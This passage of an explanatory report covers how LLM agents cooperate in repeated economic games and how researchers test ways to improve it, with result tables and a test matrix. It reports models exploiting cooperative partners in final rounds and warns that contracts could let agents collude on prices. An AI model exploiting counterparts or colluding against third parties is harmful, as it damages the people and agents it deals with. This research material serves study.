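| 70 invented, 10 real | 66 | 71 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| 78 invented, 2 real | 97 | 88 | 84 | 36 | 45 |
| 2 real only | 51 | 45 | 51 | 29 | 38 |

Since the prompt length was constant, the content of the record must have caused the recovery. A further check in the traveler's dilemma supports this, as GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 3% of decisions instead of 42% when the invented rounds included defections as well as cooperation.

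In the last two rows, hiding the old rounds brings cooperation in the first three models to about 50%, and inventing a friendly past adds another 33 to 47 points. Much of the gain therefore comes from false evidence that the partner is trustworthy, not from hiding the old rounds.

Invented histories are a poor tool for deployment. A partner who defected in every round would look to the model like a long-time cooperator who had defected only twice, and would still look that way in every later round. The researchers didn't test this, since the players were copies of one model. The method also gives the model a false account of its dealings, which would mislead anyone who relied on the model's reasoning or asked it how a negotiation had gone.

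Showing the model fewer real rounds takes less compute, but a model that sees only two rounds can't recognise a partner who cheats every fifth round. The researchers propose selective forgetting and summaries as future work. Their remedy was a LoRA adapter trained on forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game, which kept Mistral-7B's cooperation above 95% in all four games with 80 rounds visible.

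### Removing the chain of thought

Telling the models to output only their move also often reversed the decline. In the trust game with 80 rounds visible, for example, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every decision without a chain of thought and in 6.9% of decisions with one.

That figure comes from a table that lists, for each model, the game where reasoning did the most harm. Over all 28 combinations of model and game at the same history length, cooperation averages about 60% without a chain of thought and 50% with one. Cooperation was higher without one in 17 combinations, equal in seven and lower in four. In one of those four, Gemma contributed in 53% of public goods decisions when it reasoned and in none when it did not.

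The results without reasoning may be unreliable for two reasons. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B are reasoning models, so they may have reasoned first even when told to give only the move. The results at a history length of three also look odd. Gemma's public goods rate is 79% there and 0% at every other length, and several other models show similar jumps towards their rates with reasoning. Those runs may have used the wrong prompt.

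Removing the chain of thought also removes the reasoning the user wanted from the model, so it is more useful as a comparison than as a fix. If an intervention leaves cooperation at 80 rounds well below the rate without reasoning, some of the loss remains.

### Running a long-game test

A tester should vary the number of rounds played separately from the number of past rounds shown to the players. Running the same game with 2, 10, 40 and 80 past rounds visible, with and without the intervention, shows whether a gain survives a longer record. If games actually end at random, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round, only about 45% will reach round 81, the first with 80 past rounds to show. The tester then needs many more games, or a fixed length that the players don't know.

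Testing a model on prepared records, which Liu and colleagues used to isolate the effect of a stated horizon, takes less computation than playing full games. The tester writes several 80-round histories and asks the model for a single decision after each. One history might contain a lone defection in round 40, and another a long stretch of mutual defection followed by ten rounds of cooperation from the partner. A model that has learned to reciprocate should cooperate after both. This method can't show whether two players would reach such states by themselves, so a few full games are still necessary.

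Full games should also include a forced mistake. The tester changes one player's cooperative move to a defection in, say, round 20 and counts the rounds until both players cooperate again. This will expose interventions that help only while nothing goes wrong.

### Groups of different models

An intervention often reaches only some of the agents in a group, and the rest can weaken cooperation among those it reached. In Li and Shirado's ten-round public goods games, groups of only GPT-4o earned over five times as much as groups of only o1, and cooperation in groups with two of each settled below 50%. The two models' single-game cooperation rates average about 58%, so the lower result suggests that the free-riders made the others cooperate less.

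Treated agents can also influence untreated ones. For example, unprompted reasoning models cooperated more in groups that included agents with the resilient-cooperator persona. A tester should therefore replace treated agents with untreated ones one at a time, from a fully treated group down to a single treated agent, and report results for each kind separately.

Agents that share a model can still differ in how much they remember. In *The Memory Curse*, some groups of three in the public goods game had one agent that saw two past rounds and two that saw 80. The short-memory GPT-OSS-20B agent contributed 38% of the time and its partners 5%. The gap was 22 percentage points for Mistral-7B but only 5 for Gemma and 1 for Llama-4-Scout. Replacing short-memory agents with long-memory ones did not always lower the group's contributions. Llama-4-Scout groups contributed 83% of the time when all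 three agents had short memories, 90% when one did, and 46% when none did.

The researchers also paired a short-memory agent with a long-memory one in the trust game, and the short-memory agent cooperated 10 to 28 points more. The gap is harder to interpret because the short-memory agent was always the first player. If the first player is the investor, as in the version Tewolde and colleagues use, the long-memory agent had a stronger incentive not to cooperate. The second player earns more by keeping the returns whatever the investor does, while the investor does best by investing if the second player shares. Swapping the roles would show whether memory or role caused the gap.

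### Other companies' models

Affonso ran the widest test of mixed company. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played themselves and one another, five times per pairing in each game. The nine frontier models played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, so their results don't show how they would treat each other.

The conditional rates still suggest what kind of partner each model would be. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 come close to tit-for-tat. Gemini 3 Flash reciprocates 83.6% of cooperation but forgives only 0.3% of defections, so a single defection by its partner would probably end cooperation for the rest of the game. GPT-5 Nano cooperates about 2% of the time after cooperation and 1% after defection, so a partner could do little to change its behaviour. Llama 3.3 70B cooperates more often after a defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%), which rewards partners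 for defecting.

Against GPT-5 Nano, the best an intervention can do is keep the treated model's loss small. The earlier formula suggests that a player with Opus 4.6's rates would cooperate with GPT-5 Nano in about 5% of rounds. Raising cooperation with GPT-5 Nano would make the treated model worse off, whereas raising it with Gemini 3 Flash could benefit both players.

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9% of first rounds and stayed above 54% through round nine, then defected in the tenth and final round of every game. Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9% of final rounds. Affonso suggests that Opus may value cooperation in itself, but concedes that it may just not reason backwards from the end. In either case, a Gemini model would exploit its cooperation in the last round. A test with a known end should report the last round separately, because an average over ten rounds hides this loss.

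A counterpart can change without notice when its developer releases a new version. GPT-4o Mini cooperated in 50.3% of decisions, while GPT-5 Mini cooperated in 6.3%. Google's models became more cooperative, going from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. A result against one version is weak evidence about the next, so the test is worth repeating whenever either model is updated. Training an opponent to exploit the treated model, as Piche and colleagues did, gives a better idea of how badly it could fare against an unfamiliar partner.

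### Changing partners

An agent in a marketplace may meet a new counterpart every time. To test this situation, Tewolde and colleagues matched each of their six models with a random partner every round and showed it what that partner did in the last three rounds. The average payoff was 0.32 with random partners and 0.59 when the partner stayed the same, on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates.

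When the models could also see how their partner's earlier partners had behaved, the average fell to 0.23, although richer records should help in theory. The results vary enough that the two reputation systems may not really differ. But the models cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. In the prisoner's dilemma, showing fewer past rounds tended to improve cooperation between strangers. These records covered only two to four rounds, so showing history can reduce cooperation even when the history is short.

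Models with changing partners also cooperated more when another round was less likely, which is the opposite of what a selfish player should do. If these models don't respond sensibly to the length of the future, prompts that remind them of it may do little, even though such prompts worked with a fixed partner.

### Unfamiliar games and situations

Both studies indicate that results from the prisoner's dilemma overstate how well models cooperate in other games. Tewolde and colleagues found that their models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and they suspect this is because the game is simple or appears often in training data. In *The Memory Curse*, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma at every history length above zero, but almost stopped cooperating in the other three games. The studies share two authors and use the same four games, so they are not fully independent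 evidence.

The games also demand different skills. In the public goods game, players cannot single out a free-rider to punish, and in the traveler's dilemma, finding the selfish choice takes several steps of reasoning. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the opening round of these two games, even when the partner stayed the same. Researchers should therefore test an intervention on at least one game with more than two players and one with more than two moves.

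Games with payoff tables cover only a narrow range of situations. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2024 Concordia contest, which used conversations instead. A program called the Game Master narrated the scene, decided what followed from each agent's actions and kept score. The five settings involved choosing a pub, haggling, forming a state, organising labour action and taking part in a reality show. Contestants wrote the code around a model, such as its memory and calculations, rather than training one. They could practise on public scenarios before the organisers ranked the agents on new ones.

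Each scenario had two modes. In resident mode, most of the agents were copies of the contestant's agent and a few followed a background strategy, which shows whether a cooperative group withstands a few selfish agents. In visitor mode the proportions were reversed, which shows whether a newcomer adapts to the customs of the majority. Background strategies included naive altruism, stubbornness and conditional cooperation.

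Smith and colleagues report that agents had moderate success in negotiation but serious difficulty persuading others or enforcing norms. The contestants designed their agents knowing that the organisers would score cooperation, so the failures probably did not come from unwillingness to cooperate. The 2024 models are out of date, but separating public from hidden scenarios is still the right design. Someone testing an intervention can copy it by finishing the prompt or training first and then having a colleague write the test scenarios.

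The contest's score depends on the proportion of agents who play cooperatively, so it doesn't measure how many points the tested agent lost to the others. Testers who reuse the score should also record each agent's own payoff.

### Changing the rules instead of the model

The methods above change how the model plays a fixed game. Tewolde and colleagues instead change the game so that a selfish model has a reason to cooperate. They test repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts.

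A mediator is a third party that plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that all the players know. In this prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If the partner delegates, delegating earns 2 points, while acting independently earns 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. If the partner doesn't delegate, delegating earns the same as defecting. A selfish player therefore never does worse by delegating.

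A contract changes the payoffs through payments between the players. For example, it might require anyone who defects to pay the other player 2 points. Against a cooperator, defecting then earns 3 − 2 = 1 point and cooperating earns 2. Against a defector, defecting earns 1 because the two payments cancel out, and cooperating earns 0 + 2 = 2. Cooperating is the better choice in both cases, as it would be with any payment above 1 point.

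In the experiments, the models designed these rules themselves. Each model proposed a mediator or contract, the group voted, and the players then decided whether to use the winning proposal. The table gives average payoffs over four games on the scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows the payoffs after a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more.

| Rule | Equal mix of six models | After users switch |
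|---|---|---|
| Single round, no added rule | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Same partner every round | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Changing partners, partner's record visible | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column matters for anyone who modifies a model. In the simulation of single-round games, GPT-4o, the most cooperative of the six models, is driven out because the others exploit it. A model trained to cooperate with everyone would probably be driven out too if users chose models by their earnings. Where the rules reward cooperation, models that fail to cooperate are driven out instead. The simulation covers only users choosing among fixed models, so it leaves out models that learn and developers who respond.

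Contracts can produce unequal payoffs. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice in this setting. Weaker models such as GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B also often failed to delegate to mediators when it was in their interest.

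The main advantage of changing the rules is that it works on models the tester doesn't control, including those of selfish users. The disadvantage is that someone has to run the institution. A contract needs enforceable payments, a mediator needs the trust of both sides, and a reputation system needs reliable records. When two agents meet once on an open network, none of these exists, and changing the model may be the only option. Two sellers could also use a contract to keep prices high, a kind of collusion that Tewolde and colleagues warn about.

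The two approaches can be combined, but Tewolde and colleagues leave fine-tuned agents to future work. A sensible first experiment would give the same contract to a model that has had the cooperation training and one that has not. If both cooperate equally, the deployer can skip the training wherever such a contract is enforceable.

### A test matrix

The matrix below shows the points per round that the tested model should earn for each combination of intervention, game and counterpart if the intervention works exactly as intended. The prisoner's dilemma has payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the public goods game has three players with 1 point each and a multiplier of 1.5. Repeated games last 100 rounds, and the players don't know when they will end.

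| Game and counterpart | Untreated defector | Reminder about the long run | Welfare weight of 1 | Training for reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma, copy of itself | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma, constant defector | 1 | about 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma, constant cooperator | 5 | up to 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Single prisoner's dilemma, copy of itself | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
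| Repeated public goods game, two copies of itself | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Repeated public goods game, two free-riders | 1 | about 1 | 0.5 | about 1 |

The columns differ because the interventions aim at different behaviour. A selfish model that looks ahead should exploit a constant cooperator once it is sure that the other player will always cooperate, so a score near 5 in that row means that the reminder worked, even though the result is undesirable. A model that gives others' points full weight should lose to a constant defector, so a score of 0 in that row is a result of the method, not a failure to apply it. The reciprocity column assumes tit-for-tat.

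If a model trained with a new method scores 3.0 with copies of itself and 0.98 with a constant defector in the prisoner's dilemma, but 1.0 with copies in the public goods game, it has learned to reciprocate in the first game but not in one with more players. If a model given a prompt scores 2.9 with copies and 0.1 with a constant defector, anyone can exploit its cooperation, which may be acceptable among a company's own agents but not on an open market. If a model given a reminder scores 3 in the single game, the reminder is probably working as a hint to cooperate.

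The tester should run the repeated-game rows twice, with two and with 80 past rounds visible. A score that holds with two rounds but falls with 80 suggests that the problem is the long history rather than the intervention's basic logic, and showing fewer rounds may fix it. Another row should pair the model with one from another company. The ideal score in that row depends on the partner, so the tester should compare the result with the untreated model's score in the same pairing.

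Testing four conditions (reasoning off, reasoning on, a control sentence and the intervention) with 50 games per cell requires about 100,000 decisions from the tested model for the five repeated rows at one history length. Even with that many games, the 95% margin on a difference between two conditions is about 20 percentage points if every game ends in either full cooperation or full defection. A tester with a smaller budget should drop a history length or a partner before reducing the number of games, because five games per cell are too few to distinguish most interventions from chance.
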